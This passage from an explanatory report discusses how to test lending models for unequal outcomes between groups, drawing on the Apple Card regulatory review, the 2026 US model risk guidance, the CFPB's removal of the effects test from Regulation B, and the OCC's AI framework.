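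No calculation can settle which measure matters most. For a loan, wrongful refusals are usually the most direct harm, though borrowers who default suffer too. For an infection alert, the main harm is to sick patients whom the model misses. The measures do not always conflict severely. Blattner and colleagues found that different measures ranked credit models differently, but that some models did well on several at once. A bank should choose its main measure before it sees the results and report the others too.

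### Repeating the test while the model is in use

Even if a model passes before launch, a gap between groups can appear later if applicants change, a supplier updates the model, or staff begin to overrule it more often for one group. The bank should therefore test the final decisions as well as the model's outputs.

Small samples make changes hard to detect. If 100 people from each group apply every quarter, the gap in the loan example would have to move by about 19 points between two quarters before chance became an unlikely explanation. A bank with so few applicants should combine several quarters. It should also decide in advance how large a gap will trigger a review, because waiting for certainty would mean refusing good applicants for longer.

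### The Apple Card review

New York's review of the Apple Card shows how a regulator can use a model's outcomes to check it for bias. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur alleged in a viral tweet that the card's algorithm discriminated against women in setting credit limits. American Banker's *Goldman didn't discriminate with Apple Card, N.Y. regulator says* reports that the state's Department of Financial Services then opened an inquiry into Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card.

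The department looked for signs that the bank had intentionally judged applicants by sex, and analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. In March 2021 it reported no evidence of unlawful discrimination, intentional or not, according to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021). Men and women with "equivalent credit characteristics" had similar outcomes, according to FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims*.

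This is much stronger evidence than a few couples' experiences or a chart for one customer. How much it proves depends on which characteristics the department held equal. In the loan example, people from X and Y with the same three inputs always get the same score. A review that held all three equal would find no gap, even though the model refuses four times as many good applicants from Y as from X. A reviewer should hold equal only the characteristics with a demonstrated link to repayment, and also report the unadjusted gap.

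MacRumors' *Investigation Clears Goldman Sachs of Apple Card Gender Bias* (2021) reports that the department did criticise the bank's customer service and a perceived lack of transparency that had undermined consumers' trust. Better explanations might have prevented some of the suspicion of bias, but could not have shown whether it was justified.

### US guidance on checking models

In April 2026 three US banking regulators replaced their guidance on model risk, most of which dated from 2011. They were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* separates whether a model's design is sound from whether its outputs match real results, which it covers under outcomes analysis. Readers of explanations often confuse these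 two questions. To assess the design, reviewers can examine the underlying theory of some models, while for others the guidance suggests that interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical.

That separation is right, but the guidance does not mention comparing results by group. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A bank that wrongly refuses 120 good applicants loses money, but the loss does not show up in its accounts the way a default would.

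The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although regulators can still act against violations of the law and unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, supports removing a framework that did not suit language models but calls it risky to put nothing in its place. The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In the same bulletin, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

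### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

Until July 2026, an outcome test could show that a US lender had broken federal credit law even if nobody had intended to discriminate. As Blattner and Spiess describe it, a case based on effects had three stages. First, the plaintiff had to show that a practice disproportionately disadvantaged a protected group. The lender then had to show that the practice met a legitimate business need. If it did, the plaintiff could still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would reasonably meet that need. These stages closely match the search for a gap, a cause and a better model.

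The CFPB's amendment to Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for this effects test. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that a lender still may not treat people differently because of a protected characteristic, or use a neutral input as a proxy intended to favour or harm a group. In the loan example, a bank would break the rule if it used district to exclude group Y, but probably not if it used district only because it seemed to predict repayment, however large the gap.

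The bureau mainly argued that the Act's wording, unlike the Fair Housing Act's, does not cover unintended effects, and that matching the regulation to the statute mattered more than lenders' and borrowers' reliance on the old rule. Its acting director, Russell Vought, also presented the change as part of the administration's campaign against race-based policies, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). Critics told the bureau that the change would make discrimination much harder to prove as lenders relied more on AI.

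NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* replies that regulators and courts had accepted the effects test for almost 50 years. It adds that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, and that Congress modelled it on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already allowed claims based on effects. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows such claims.

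Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, suing in federal court in Washington, D.C., argues that the rule conflicts with the Act, that the bureau allowed only 32 days for comments and answered them inadequately, and that its acting director lacked the authority to issue the rule. The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the other suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, Rouzer reports.

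Lending decisions can still be unlawful under other laws because of their effects. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages and home improvement loans, covers unintended discrimination. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such discrimination, but a repeal would not overturn the Court's ruling. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, some state laws allow similar claims. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that unequal effects may be unlawful there.

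A lender that operates nationally therefore still has good legal reasons to test its models by group. Federal supervision gives it less reason to do so, because the OCC has stopped examining national banks for unintended discrimination. FindKnowDo's *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight* welcomes this change and notes that banks had often called the examiners' statistics flawed, including comparisons with supposedly similar banks. That complaint applies less to testing one bank's model on its own applicants.

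### The OCC's framework for AI

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after a recent executive order's term for AI, creates no new requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one of several factors a bank could consider when rating a system's risk, along with the consequences of a decision and whether it can be reversed. The OCC acknowledges that opaque systems can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the law.

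Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework ignores the danger of AI rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports further complaints that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for risk, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

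Morrison Foerster's summary partly supports both. The framework mentions boards and senior managers only to list what they "may" do. It tells examiners not to require a separate statement of how much AI risk a bank will accept, but suggests that a board may adopt one.

Better Markets has also called for a guaranteed explanation of every refusal made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already entitles refused applicants to the principal reasons. In the loan example, all 120 good applicants refused in group Y could receive accurate reasons and still not learn that the model refuses good applicants from their group four times as often. An independent auditor with the repayment records could detect this difference.
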